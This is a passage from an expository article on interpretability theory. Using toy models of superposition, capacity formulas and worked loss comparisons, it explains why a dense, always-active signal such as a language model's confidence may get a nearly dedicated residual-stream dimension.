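# Why toy models of superposition predict that always-active signals such as confidence get nearly their own dimension

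## The claim, and the toy model it comes from

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers, then updates that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Superposition is the leading hypothesis among interpretability researchers about how those numbers represent information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual statement of it, which is that models encode more features of their input than their hidden representations have dimensions. The directions for these features then cannot all be at right angles to each other, although they can come close. When two directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the other, an error called interference.

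In small networks trained as toy models of superposition, features that are rarely active share dimensions, while features that are often active and matter a lot for the training loss get their own. A language model predicts at every token with some degree of confidence, so confidence is relevant everywhere in a text, unlike a feature for French or for a particular politician. If real models follow the same pattern, confidence should get nearly its own dimension, meaning a direction that hardly overlaps with those of other features.

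### Features, and the path to the output

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a token referring to a certain famous person. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the network's activation space, with a strength that varies from input to input. If only features 1 and 2 are active, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. Each additional active feature adds its own term. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The step from features to activations has to be linear, but the features themselves can be complicated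 functions of the text.

The most important vector in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is the residual stream, and each token position has one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a simplified description in which each layer adds two vectors to the stream. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the other comes from an MLP, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. All the layers therefore add to the same limited set of dimensions.

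Transformers also normalise the stream, commonly with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, rescaling it by its overall size before a layer reads it and again before the output. A LessWrong post, *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers*, uses a model whose stream has 768 dimensions, so normalisation sets the final vector's length to $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7, whatever its length was before. A large addition in one direction therefore makes everything else in the vector smaller after normalisation.

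The last step multiplies the normalised stream by the unembedding, a matrix with one column of weights for each token in the vocabulary (a little over 50,000 in the same model). The dot product of the normalised stream with a column is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Confidence is a property of this final distribution. The usual measure is output entropy,

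$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms it reaches about 10.8 when the model spreads its probability evenly over that vocabulary. High entropy means low confidence. Since there is a distribution at every position, there is an entropy at every position too, and it keeps changing. That makes confidence a dense signal: one that is active, and varies, on nearly every token.

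### The toy model

The idea that density and importance determine which features share dimensions comes from a toy network. Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network could compress $n$ features into $m < n$ dimensions and then recover them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they made synthetic data with three properties they expected real features to have. Most features are rare (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King), features outnumber neurons, and some features reduce the loss far more than others.

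Each input is a vector $x$ whose entries are the features. Entry $x_i$ is zero with probability $S_i$, its sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature's activation density is $1 - S_i$, the share of inputs on which it is non-zero. In most experiments all features have the same sparsity $S$. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary and think an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural.

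The network compresses the input and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and its column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden space. The length $|W_i|$ is close to 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if the network drops it. The network uses the transpose of $W$ to read the features back out of the hidden space. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias $b$ can fill in the average value of a dropped feature, and when it is negative it removes small amounts of interference.

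Training minimises a weighted squared error,

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

in which the importance $I_i$ is just a multiplier on the error in feature $i$. There is no text here and no next token to predict. The network's whole job is to copy its input through a bottleneck.

The paper's opening demonstration uses five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. With dense features, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. Its best output for a dropped feature is that feature's mean, which is 0.5 if the feature is always active.

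At 80% sparsity the network represents four features as two antipodal pairs. The two features in each pair lie on one line and point in opposite directions, so the hidden value along that line is $x_1 - x_2$. Suppose $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is zero. Reading along the first direction gives 0.8. Reading along the second gives −0.8, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. The scheme fails only when both features in a pair are active, which happens on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of inputs if they are independent. The network still doesn't represent the least important feature.

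At 90% sparsity, all five features fit in the plane, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions overlap positively (the cosine of 72° is about 0.31), so ReLU alone no longer removes all the interference, and the negative bias has to offset some of it.

The ReLU is essential for superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without it, and that version represented the $m$ most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were.

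Within each of these runs, all five features are equally sparse, and their shared sparsity changes from run to run. Confidence would instead be one dense signal among thousands of sparse features, so the pentagon result doesn't show how it would be represented.

### Capacity: how much of a dimension a feature has

"Nearly its own dimension" needs a number behind it. Elhage and colleagues define one, which they call the dimensionality of a feature and which other work calls its capacity:

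$$D_i = \frac{|W_i|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

$\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature $i$. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all features, including $i$ itself, onto the direction of $i$, so each feature with a component along that direction increases it.

If the directions have length 1, a feature at right angles to all the others has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 1 + 0, so its capacity is 1 and it has a dedicated dimension. In an antipodal pair, the partner's projection is −1, which squares to 1, so each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For a feature at a corner of the pentagon, the five squared cosines add up to 2.5, so its capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5. A dropped feature's capacity counts as 0.

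| Sparsity of all five features | Arrangement in two dimensions | Capacities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | two features at right angles, three dropped | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 80% | two antipodal pairs, one dropped | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2 |
| 90% | pentagon | 2/5 each | 2 |

The capacities add up to the number of dimensions every time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the general rule that capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. A feature has a capacity of exactly 1 only if it is orthogonal to every other feature. So if confidence takes a whole dimension, the remaining features have one fewer to share.

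Capacity describes only geometry. Shi and colleagues point out that it does not determine how accurately a decoder can recover a feature, or whether the network uses that feature. Their example is two on-off features represented in opposite directions. If each is active on 5% of inputs, a ReLU decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each, yet each has a capacity of only one half. So being able to read confidence from a direction in a real model does not show that confidence has that dimension to itself.

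For a feature to have nearly its own dimension, its total overlap with all the other features must be small, because even slight overlaps add up. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 and an average squared cosine of 1/768. But if a feature of length 1 shares that space with 7,680 others of the same length in random directions, their squared projections onto its direction sum to about 10, so its capacity is only about 1/11, or 0.09.

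Even a capacity of 1 would not show why the feature has its own dimension. A layer with room for all its features can keep them all orthogonal, even the rare and unimportant ones. Saying that a model has *reserved* a dimension for confidence is a causal claim that dimensions were scarce and that training kept other features out of this one because sharing it would have raised the loss.

### From five features to confidence

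Elhage and colleagues think it fair to say that neural networks behave this way in at least some regimes, but they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Zhao states the general form of the inference most directly. Dense features, important features and features that need low error, in Zhao's words, "tend to receive cleaner directions", whereas rare or unimportant ones are cheaper to pack together. The reason is that a frequent feature runs into others on more inputs and so pays more for the same overlap. This is a reading of the toy model, though, and not a theorem: Zhao labels the proposition behind it "informal" and offers a proof idea. (The caption to a schematic diagram in the same chapter has models pushed *towards* superposition as features become dense. That contradicts the text unless "dense" means "numerous" there.)

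*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a related prediction based on co-occurrence. Mutually exclusive features can safely share a subspace, while co-occurrence pushes features towards orthogonal directions. A signal that is active on every token co-occurs with every other feature, so there is no obvious candidate for it to share a subspace with.

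Frequent features do not always get clean directions, because frequency is only one of the things that shape the geometry. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) tested a network that represents words from natural text in 800 dimensions and found the 522 most frequent words in what it terms linear superposition, meaning that their directions overlap but a purely linear readout can still recover them. Overlap does less harm when features are correlated, since some of the interference then pushes the readout toward the correct value.

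Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Zhao applies the argument to a model's confidence. That step is an extrapolation from the toy results, so it is less certain than the results themselves.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, uses similar language about truth. It reports that when a model knows a fact, a single direction separates true from false statements with an AUC of 0.795 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), close to what a probe of the full vector achieves. It concludes that the residual stream has "in effect, dedicated an axis" to truth. But the AUC measures how well truth can be read from one direction. It doesn't show how many other features have a component along that direction, and the study's reasoning doesn't involve density.

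The LessWrong post on the 768-dimensional model comes closest to the claim about confidence itself. Its author found that dimension 275 of the residual stream acts as an "uncertainty vector". When the whole normalised stream lies along it, the model predicts roughly the overall frequency of each token in the training text, which is a sensible guess for a model that knows nothing about the context. Neurons that respond to ambiguous contexts push the value further in that direction, and neurons that recognise a specific fact push it back. The signal is not confined to one dimension of the stream, however. The best fit puts about half of its weight on dimension 275 and a quarter each on dimensions 360 and 573. (A single direction can be spread over several coordinates, so this alone does not count against a high capacity.)

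The author's explanation also doesn't involve interference. The token for "the" makes up 3.36% of the training text, and its random starting value in dimension 275 happened to be extreme, about −3.7. Training amplified that accident over the first few steps until 98% of activations were moving the same way. The unembedding has no bias term to store the token frequencies directly, so there was pressure to store them somewhere in the residual stream.

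## Why sharing a dimension with an always-active signal is costly

A toy model with two features and one dimension is enough to test whether interference would keep other features out of an always-active signal's dimension. The harm from interference rises steeply, but whether sharing is still worthwhile also depends on how important each feature is.

### Benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues begin with the version of their network that has no ReLU. They adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks and write its loss as two competing terms:

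$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-|W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first term is the feature benefit. It is zero for a feature whose direction has length 1 and rises to $I_i$ if the network drops the feature, so representing more features reduces this term. The second term is interference. If features $i$ and $j$ overlap, feature $i$ distorts the reading of feature $j$, and the penalty is weighted by the importance of $j$. The overlap is squared, so opposite directions are as bad as identical ones.

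With two features and one hidden dimension, the weights $W = [1, 0]$ give the dimension to feature 1 and have a loss of $I_2$, because they forgo the benefit of representing feature 2. The weights $W = [1, -1]$ store both features in opposite directions and forgo no benefit, but interference between the features produces a loss of $I_1 + I_2$, which is always greater than $I_2$. According to Elhage and colleagues, the same holds for any number of features and dimensions, which is why their network without a ReLU never used superposition.

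This formula assumes that all features vary equally. Shi and colleagues give a more general version, in which the penalty for an overlap also depends on the covariance of the features. For independent features with their means removed, the interference that feature $i$ causes in feature $j$ is proportional to the variance of $x_i$. In the toy data, an always-active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. A feature active on 1% of inputs has a variance of about 0.0033. So in a linear network, the always-active feature causes about 25 times as much interference through the same overlap.

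### When only one feature is active

With the ReLU back in place, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features. If all $n$ features have the same sparsity $S$,

$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)S^{n-1}L_1 + S^n L_0,$$

where $L_k$ collects the loss from inputs with exactly $k$ active features. As $S$ approaches 1, the last two terms dominate. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases, because any output on an empty input is an error. That leaves the loss on inputs with one active feature:

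$$L_1 = \sum_i \int_0^1 I_i\big(x_i - \text{ReLU}(|W_i|^2 x_i + b_i)\big)^2 dx_i + \sum_{i\neq j}\int_0^1 I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i\,x_i + b_j)^2\, dx_i.$$

The first sum is the benefit term, which measures the error in reading the active feature. The second is the interference term, which measures the false signal that the active feature produces in features that are off. If the overlap $W_j\cdot W_i$ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU removes this false signal, as it did for the antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore call negative interference "free" in this case.

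Arrangements other than antipodal pairs also save dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart and overlaps of −1/2. If one is active at 0.8, the outputs for the other two are −0.4 before the ReLU and zero after it. Two dimensions are therefore enough to recover all three features exactly, as long as only one is active at a time.

As in the pentagon, positive overlaps need a negative bias, which also lowers a feature's reading when it is on. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) analyses data in which each input has exactly one active feature and some features are more frequent than others. It concludes that small negative biases, about the size of the overlaps, can remove the interference while keeping the active feature's value close to correct. Such data cannot include an always-active signal alongside other features,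 because if one signal were always on, no other feature ever could be.

Several sparse features can be active at once. With 100 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, about 37% of inputs have no active feature, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. But a feature suffers interference only when features that overlap with it are active. Elhage and colleagues point out that in trained toy networks each feature often interferes with only a few others (just one, in an antipodal pair), so the case of a single active feature matters more than these percentages suggest.

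### A partner that is never alone

Let $p_i = 1 - S_i$ be the activation density of feature $i$. If two features are independent, feature 2 is active without feature 1 with probability $p_2(1-p_1)$. If feature 1 is always active, this probability is zero, so feature 2 never appears alone, and the case in which the ReLU would have protected its reading never occurs.

This table shows how often each case occurs for an antipodal pair, first with two rare features and then with an always-active signal as feature 1.

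| Active features | Both densities 1% | Feature 1 always active, feature 2 at 1% | Error from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0% | none |
| Feature 1 alone | 0.99% | 99% | none |
| Feature 2 alone | 0.99% | 0% | none |
| Both | 0.01% | 1% | both readings too low |

The always-active signal interferes with its partner whenever the partner appears and does no harm on the other 99% of inputs. This interference is 100 times as frequent as it is between two rare features that are each active on 1% of inputs.

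*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what individual neurons in language models respond to, distinguishes two kinds of interference between overlapping features. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the network has to determine which, and simultaneous interference occurs when both are active. For independent features of equal density $p$, the probability of simultaneous interference is proportional to $p^2$, while the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$. Making both features rarer therefore reduces simultaneous interference faster than it reduces the benefit, so sharing a dimension eventually becomes worthwhile. Alternating interference is also proportional to $p$, but nonlinear functions can remove much of it.

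An always-active signal interferes with its partner whenever the partner is active, which happens with probability $p_2$. As the partner gets rarer, the harm from interference and the benefit of sharing fall at the same rate, so rarity no longer makes sharing more worthwhile.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* adds that even an important and very common feature probably has some rare features that it seldom occurs with, and may share a dimension with those. For example, a feature for English text could share a dimension with a feature for a phrase found only in French. An always-active signal has no such partner because it is active whenever any other feature is.

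The damage can also carry over into later layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider two features that a network has to multiply by two. If they form an antipodal pair, a single weight can do both jobs. But that weight acts on the difference $x_1 - x_2$. When both features are active, it doubles the error along with the signal, and with an always-active feature in the pair this happens whenever the other one appears. (Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.)

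### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues compared three sets of fixed weights for two features in one dimension: $[1, 0]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$. They calculated the loss for each while varying the importance of one feature and the features' shared sparsity. The formulas below extend that calculation to features with different densities to show how sharing a dimension affects the loss. They are not in the paper, but they follow from its definitions if the features are independent.

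Under sharing, with $W = [1, -1]$ and zero biases, the hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are

$$x'_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad x'_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Suppose $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$. The hidden value is 0.3, so the network outputs 0.3 for feature 1 and zero for feature 2. Both outputs are too low by 0.3. In general, when both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. No decoder could fix this reliably, because $x_1 = 0.3$ with feature 2 absent gives the same hidden value.

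The smaller of two independent uniform values has density $2(1-m)$, so its mean square is

$$\int_0^1 m^2\cdot 2(1-m)\,dm = \frac{2}{3}-\frac{2}{4} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

This error occurs with probability $p_1p_2$ and affects both features, which gives

$$L_{\text{share}} = \frac{p_1p_2\,(I_1+I_2)}{6}.$$

If the network dedicates the dimension to feature 1 instead, with $W = [1, 0]$, it reads feature 1 perfectly and drops feature 2. Its best constant output for feature 2 is the mean, $p_2/2$, which the bias can supply. The remaining error is the variance of feature 2. Since the mean square of $x_2$ is $p_2/3$,

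$$L_{\text{dedicate}} = I_2\left(\frac{p_2}{3}-\frac{p_2^2}{4}\right).$$

Now set both importances to 1 and keep feature 2 at a density of 0.01.

| Density of feature 1 | Cost of sharing | Cost of dedicating to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.00331 |
| 0.1 | 0.00033 | 0.00331 |
| 0.5 | 0.00167 | 0.00331 |
| 0.9 | 0.00300 | 0.00331 |
| 1 | 0.00333 | 0.00331 |

For two rare features, sharing a dimension adds about 100 times less loss than dropping one of them. Sharing no longer has any advantage once feature 1 is always active.

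The advantage of sharing vanishes slowly, though. With equal importance, sharing is better as long as $p_1 < 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}p_2$, which is 0.9925 here. Sharing is therefore still slightly better for a feature active on 90% of inputs. So this calculation gives no reason to expect a feature that is common but not always active to get its own dimension, unless it is also more important than its partner.

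The break-even point depends on the choice of uniform values. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two on-off features of equal density $p$ and equal importance. Sharing gives an expected loss of $2p^2$, because when both features are on, the hidden value is zero and the network misses both. Giving one feature the whole dimension gives a loss of $p$ if the network always outputs zero for the other, so sharing is better below a density of 1/2. They note that outputting the dropped feature's mean would do better. That reduces the loss to $p(1-p)$ and lowers the break-even density to 1/3, compared with 4/7 for uniform values.

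With on-off features of unequal density, sharing costs $2p_1p_2$ and dedicating costs $p_2(1-p_2)$. If feature 2 has a density of 0.01, sharing stops paying once feature 1 is on for about half of all inputs. Uniform values are more forgiving, since a collision destroys only the smaller of the two values and part of the larger one survives. (An on-off feature that is *always* on would be a constant, which a bias can supply without using a dimension. The signal has to vary for the problem to arise.)

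### How importance changes the answer

The last row of the table was almost a tie because the signal and its partner were equally important. If the partner has a density of 0.01 and is ten times as important as the always-active signal ($I_1 = 1$ and $I_2 = 10$), sharing gives a loss of 0.018 and dedicating the dimension to the signal gives a loss of 0.033, so sharing is better. If the signal is ten times as important instead ($I_1 = 10$ and $I_2 = 1$), the loss from sharing is still 0.018, but the loss from dedicating the dimension is only 0.0033.

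The reason is easiest to see per appearance of the partner. If the partner is very rare, dropping it costs about $I_2/3$ each time it appears. Sharing reduces the partner's error to $I_2/6$ but adds an error of $I_1/6$ to the signal. The network therefore saves $I_2/6$ and pays $I_1/6$, so the signal should keep the dimension when $I_1 > I_2$. The partner's density drops out, since both the saving and the payment occur only when the partner appears. Without the approximation, the condition is

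$$I_1 > I_2\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}p_2\right),$$

which is $I_1 > 0.985\,I_2$ at a density of 0.01.

The model can also drop the always-active signal and give the dimension to the rare feature, with $W = [0, 1]$. The best constant output for the signal is then 0.5, and the loss is the signal's variance times its importance, $I_1/12$.

| $I_1$ (signal) | $I_2$ (partner) | Share | Dedicate to signal | Drop signal | Cheapest |
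|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.0033 | 0.83 | dedicate |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00333 | 0.00331 | 0.083 | dedicate, barely |
| 1 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.083 | share |
| 1 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.083 | drop signal |

Dropping the signal is cheaper than sharing only if the partner is more than 49 times as important. Between that point and rough equality, the best of these arrangements is to share. An always-active signal can therefore end up in superposition even in a setting this simple, if the feature competing with it matters more per unit of error. (With more dimensions, an important rare feature could pair with another rare feature instead, which helps the signal.)

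The word "importance" can mislead here because it has two meanings. $I_i$ is the weight on squared error in feature $i$, regardless of how often the feature appears. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the word for the expected reduction in loss from representing a feature, which already includes how often it appears. Being always active raises a signal's importance in this second sense. With $I_1 = I_2 = 1$, representing the signal perfectly reduces the expected loss by 0.083, compared with 0.0033 for its partner.

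The two meanings give different predictions. Suppose both features reduce the loss by the same total amount, which requires $I_2$ to be about 25 times $I_1$. Sharing then adds about 0.044 to the loss, while dropping either feature adds 0.083, so sharing is clearly better. A signal whose importance comes only from small gains over many tokens is therefore less likely to get its own dimension than one that also matters a lot on each token.

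Density and importance also trade off. Sharing beats dedicating the dimension to feature 1 when

$$p_1 < \frac{2-\tfrac{3}{2}p_2}{1+I_1/I_2}.$$

A sufficiently important feature can get its own dimension well before it is always active. If its partner is active on 1% of inputs, a feature three times as important as the partner should stop sharing once it is active on about half of all inputs. At ten times the importance, the threshold is 18%.

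### What better weights could change

All these penalties are for fixed weights and simple biases. Training can change both, so a trained network may do better than any option in the table.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. The best weights were often similar, but not equal, to the fixed ones. He also found that when both features are dense and important, the best weights can be close to $W = [1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}]$, a solution the fixed set leaves out. The two features then point the *same* way, and the network outputs their average for both. He calls this the "confused feature" regime.

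For two always-active features of importance 1, the confused solution has a loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dedicating the dimension to one feature without a bias. If a bias supplies the mean of the dropped feature, dedicating the dimension also gives a loss of 1/12, so the confused solution has no advantage. It doesn't help when one feature is always active and the other is rare, because the output for the rare feature would be half the always-active feature's value on nearly every input. Without biases, the total loss would be about 0.17.

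Small adjustments to the antipodal arrangement matter more. In the near-tie, with equal importances, $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, lengthening the rare feature's direction from 1 to 1.2 makes that feature easier to read when the signal is also present, although it disturbs the signal more. The loss from sharing falls from 0.00333 to about 0.00306, which is lower than the 0.00331 from dedicating the dimension. Keeping the original weights and adding a small positive bias of about 0.06 to the rare feature's output also makes sharing better than dedicating, with a loss of about 0.0032.

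The rule $I_1 > I_2$ is therefore only approximate. If the rare feature's length can vary while everything else stays fixed, giving the signal its own dimension is better only when the signal is at least about 1.15 times as important as a very rare partner. This small change to the rule doesn't affect the large differences in the table, and it hardly matters for a signal ten times as important as its partner.

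### The cost of a slight overlap

Full sharing is the extreme case. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, features can overlap slightly instead, and the same calculation gives the price. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 with a small negative overlap $-\varepsilon$. When both are active, each lowers the reading of the other by $\varepsilon$ times its own value. Since a uniform value has a mean square of 1/3, the cost is approximately

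$$\frac{p_1p_2\,(I_1+I_2)\,\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

An always-active signal again incurs 100 times as much loss as a feature with a density of 0.01 would for the same overlap with the same partner. But the loss shrinks with the square of the overlap. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and equal importance, an always-active signal and a partner with a density of 0.01 together incur a loss of about 0.00007, only 2% of the loss from dropping the partner. Removing one such overlap would reduce the loss very little, so the argument predicts a nearly dedicated dimension, but not necessarily a fully dedicated one.

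Many slight overlaps are a different matter. Take the earlier example of 7,680 features with random directions in 768 dimensions, whose squared overlaps with the signal sum to about 10, and suppose that each is active on 1% of inputs. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the errors in a plain linear reading of the signal add up to a mean square of about

$$10\times\frac{0.01}{3} \approx 0.033.$$

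The signal's own variance is 0.083, so the interference is about 40% as large as the variation that the network is trying to read.

A rare feature in the same space is subject to similar noise, but it is off on 99% of inputs, where a negative bias with a ReLU can suppress much of that noise. An always-active signal is never off, so any threshold high enough to remove the noise would also distort the values the network uses. The main way to reduce the noise is therefore to make the other features overlap less with the signal.

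## When a feature gets a whole dimension, a fraction or none

Keeping other features away from an always-active signal leaves those features less space. A model of two features competing for one dimension can't show whether that is worthwhile in a layer with hundreds of dimensions and thousands of features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats capacity as a fixed total and works out which features should get a whole dimension, which should share and which the network should drop. The allocation depends on importance and on kurtosis, a statistic closely related to activation density.

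### The price of capacity

The capacities of a layer's features can add up to at most $D$, the layer's number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never increases the loss. The best network therefore uses all the available capacity, and one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

The marginal value of capacity for feature $i$ is the amount by which the loss falls per unit of extra capacity, $-\partial L/\partial C_i$. Suppose two features both have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, but different marginal values. Moving a little capacity to the feature with the higher value would reduce the loss. At the optimum no such move remains, so all features with fractional capacities have the same marginal value. This common value, $P$, acts as the price of capacity, and every feature falls into one of three cases:

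| Capacity of the feature | Marginal value at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | at most $P$, even for the first bit of capacity |
| between 0 and 1 | exactly $P$ |
| 1 | at least $P$, even for the last bit of capacity |

The marginal benefit required for a feature to get capacity rises when more features need space and falls when the layer gets wider. The reasoning also works for other definitions of capacity, as long as each allocation within the limits can be produced by some set of weights. Scherlis and colleagues prove that their definition meets this condition.

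Features only end up with fractional capacities if returns diminish, meaning that each extra bit of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss less than the bit before. Capacity then shifts between features until an extra bit would reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional capacity. With increasing returns, each extra bit reduces the loss more than the last. If two identical features have a capacity of 1/2 each, moving a little from one to the other reduces the loss, and the next transfer reduces it even more. This continues until one feature has a whole dimension and the other has none. A network whose features all have increasing returns therefore has no superposition.

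### A network that adds up squares

To find out which kind of returns a feature has, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that computes something, unlike the networks of Elhage and colleagues, which copy their input. The target is a single number,

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2,$$

where the features $x_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Scherlis and colleagues call the coefficient $v_i$ the importance of feature $i$. It scales the feature's contribution to the output, whereas importance in the earlier model was a weight on squared error.

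The network has $D$ neurons. Each one squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output adds up these squares and a bias:

$$\tilde{y} = |Wx|^2 + b.$$

With one neuron per feature, the network could match the target exactly. With fewer, some neurons have to handle several features, and squaring a sum creates products of different features, as in $(x_1+x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$. The target contains no $2x_1x_2$, so this term is an error, and it is the form that interference takes in this model.

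With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (k-1)\sum_i \big(|W_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum measures how far the network is from giving each square its correct coefficient, and the second measures interference. The number $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$ is the kurtosis of the features. In general, kurtosis is the mean fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

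The smallest possible case, two features of importance 1 competing for a single neuron, shows why 3 is the critical value. This comparison is not in the paper but follows from its loss. Dropping one feature gives a loss of $k-1$. Sharing the neuron, with both directions at their best length, gives a loss of $4(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is less than $k-1$ exactly when $k > 3$. At $k=3$ both losses are 2, while at $k=300$ sharing gives a loss of about 4 and dropping a feature gives 299.

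For any number of features, the definition of capacity turns the interference term into a sum over single features. With $n_i = |W_i|^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i\left[(k-1)(n_i-v_i)^2 + 2n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i}-1\right)\right].$$

Each feature's share of the loss now depends only on its own length and capacity. The overlaps with all the other features matter only through $C_i$, which Scherlis and colleagues found surprising. Choosing the best length for each capacity gives the marginal value

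$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i+2}\right)^2.$$

The sign of $k-3$ determines the kind of returns. If $k$ is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity and returns diminish. For a feature of importance 1, the marginal values are:

| Kurtosis | At capacity 0 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44,700 | 178 | 7.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
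| 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 2 |

For a feature with a kurtosis of 300, the first small increment of capacity provides over 20,000 times as much benefit as the last. The feature gets most of its benefit from a small fraction of a dimension.

Setting the marginal value equal to the price gives the allocation. It is simplest to write the price as $P = 2\lambda^2$, so that $\lambda$ can be compared directly with importance. (Scherlis and colleagues also use $\lambda$ for the price itself in their general argument.) For $k > 3$,

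$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. A feature gets a whole dimension if $v_i > \lambda$. The network drops it if $v_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$. Between those values the feature shares, and its capacity rises in a straight line with its importance. At $k \le 3$ there is no range of importance in which features share, and the $D$ most important features get a dimension each.

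Scherlis and colleagues analyze a case where one feature has importance $V$ and all the others have importance 1. With six features, three dimensions and $k=300$, their formulas imply that the network drops that one feature if $V$ is below 0.011 and gives it a whole dimension if $V$ is above about 2.5. At $k=3$, the feature goes straight from no dimension to a whole one as $V$ passes 1.

### From kurtosis to density

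Kurtosis rises as a feature becomes rarer. If a feature is active with probability $p$, its active values have mean 0, and its overall variance is 1, then the active values have variance $1/p$. The feature's overall kurtosis $k$ is then the kurtosis of its active values divided by $p$. With Gaussian active values, a feature active on 1% of inputs has $k = 3/0.01 = 300$, and an always-active feature has $k = 3$.

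The most important feature that still shares a dimension is $(k-1)/2$ times as important as the least important feature the network keeps. The table gives this ratio for Gaussian values and for values spread evenly on both sides of zero.

| Activation density | Kurtosis, Gaussian values | Range of importance that leads to sharing | Kurtosis, uniform values | Range of importance that leads to sharing |
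|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 150-fold | 180 | 90-fold |
| 10% | 30 | 14.5-fold | 18 | 8.5-fold |
| 50% | 6 | 2.5-fold | 3.6 | 1.3-fold |
| 100% | 3 | none | 1.8 | none |

With uniform values, the range over which features share a dimension disappears at a density of 60%. An always-active signal can still share if its values have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For example, one with Laplace-distributed values has a kurtosis of 6, so it shares over the same 2.5-fold range as a Gaussian feature active on half of all inputs. Density therefore matters here only through its effect on kurtosis.

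### One dense signal among many sparse features

Scherlis and colleagues give every feature the same kurtosis, so their formulas describe a layer whose features are all dense or all sparse. Modeling a dense signal among sparse features requires a separate kurtosis $k_i$ for each feature. Their paper does not include this extension, but it needs only one change to their derivation.

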